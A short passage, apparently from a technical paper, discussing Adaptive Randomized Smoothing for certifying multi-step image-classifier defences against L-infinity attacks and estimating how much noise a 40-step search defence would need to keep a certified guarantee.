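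The closest result is *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024), which certifies a defence against L_infinity attacks that has several steps, each of which can depend on the results of earlier ones. The system uses a noisy version of the image to choose a mask that focuses later steps on particular parts of the image. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy by up to 1.6 points over ordinary smoothing.

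The same approach could in principle certify a search, but every step would have to work from a noisy copy. Forty independent noisy copies give as much information about an image as one copy with √40, or about 6.3, times less noise. To keep the protection of σ = 0.25 over 40 steps, the defender would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.6 at each step, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Existing ball searches add no noise to the received image before using it as the centre of the ball in each projection.
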